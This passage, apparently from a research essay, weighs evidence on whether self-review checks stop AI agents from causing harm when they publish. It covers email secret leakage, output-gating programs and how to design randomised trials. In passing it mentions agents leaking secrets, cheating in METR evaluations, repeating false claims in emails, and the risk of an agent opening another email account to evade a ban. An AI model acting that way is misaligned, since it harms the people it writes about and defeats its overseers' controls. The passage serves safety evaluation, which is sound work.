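With ordinary requests, the self-check in the first design ran an average of 1.06 times per email, so it sent back only a few drafts, and 17 of the final emails leaked secrets. The evaluator that found those leaks came from the same model family but had a list of the secrets in each task, so the model could evidently recognise these leaks when told what to look for. Cai and colleagues didn't have people grade all the emails, so these figures exclude any leaks that the evaluator also missed.

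Most of the improvement under pressing requests seems to come from the rewriting. With the rewrite alone, 32 emails leaked, compared with 28 when the check followed. In a separate test on stored drafts, the full list led to less leakage than a generic instruction to rewrite the email, by 36% with ordinary requests and 54% with pressing ones. This agrees with the experiments on code, in which specific guidance prevented more vulnerabilities than a general reminder. Cai and colleagues did not test a condition without any protection, so their results don't show how many leaks the self-check prevented on its own.

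Their system also prevents the agent from skipping the review. A program intercepts each email, sends only the exact text that passed review, and blocks the email if no version passes within the allowed number of attempts. If the agent changes a word afterwards, the review starts again. *PiSAs* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for messages between agents. For MJ Rathbun, such a program would have had to control every route to publication, including the command-line tool the agent used to post on GitHub. Willison makes the same point about the AI Village, where an agent with unrestricted browser access could have opened another email account.

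### What would show that a check reduces harm

Lists of incidents can't show whether self-review helps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, includes only the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating from METR's own evaluations, along with incidents from public documents and from companies. Such a list shows what can go wrong, but not how often. It also can't show how many incidents a check has prevented, because when an agent holds back a publication, there is no victim and usually no report.

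The AI Village's ban on unsolicited email is also weak evidence. One organiser said the agents were complying and had completely changed their approach, but that was on the first day, after public complaints, and there was no comparison group.

A randomised trial of the same agents with and without the check, as suggested earlier for coding checklists, would be convincing if it counted harm as well as faults. Harm could include false statements about people, private details that reached the wrong reader, and losses to anyone who followed bad advice. People who don't know which runs had the check should judge the results and also count the useful messages it blocked or delayed, because a check could prevent harm simply by stopping the agent from publishing.

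Goel and Gurevych come closest to this design, since they compared the same scenarios with and without their interventions. But they measured whether a simulated message contained a forbidden detail, and the harm from a leaked detail may range from none to serious. Studies of surgical checklists, by contrast, counted deaths and complications. It is unclear whether anyone has run a comparable trial with agents that publish to real readers.

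Serious harm is probably rare, which makes it hard to test whether self-review prevents it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 publications causes serious harm and self-review halves that rate. A trial would need about 47,000 publications in each group, with and without self-review, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the tasks were so difficult that 1 in 10 publications did harm, about 430 per group would be enough. Stress tests are therefore a good place to start, but a check that works on scenarios chosen to provoke leaks may do less for ordinary email, where the agent would seldom have leaked anything.

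An organisation that already sends tens of thousands of agent-written messages a month could run the larger trial at little cost. It could switch self-review on for a random half of its conversations or customers, keep its other safeguards in place for all, and compare complaints, corrections and confirmed leaks. It should not randomise individual messages, because an agent that makes a false claim in one email tends to repeat it in the next, as happened in the Heifer emails.
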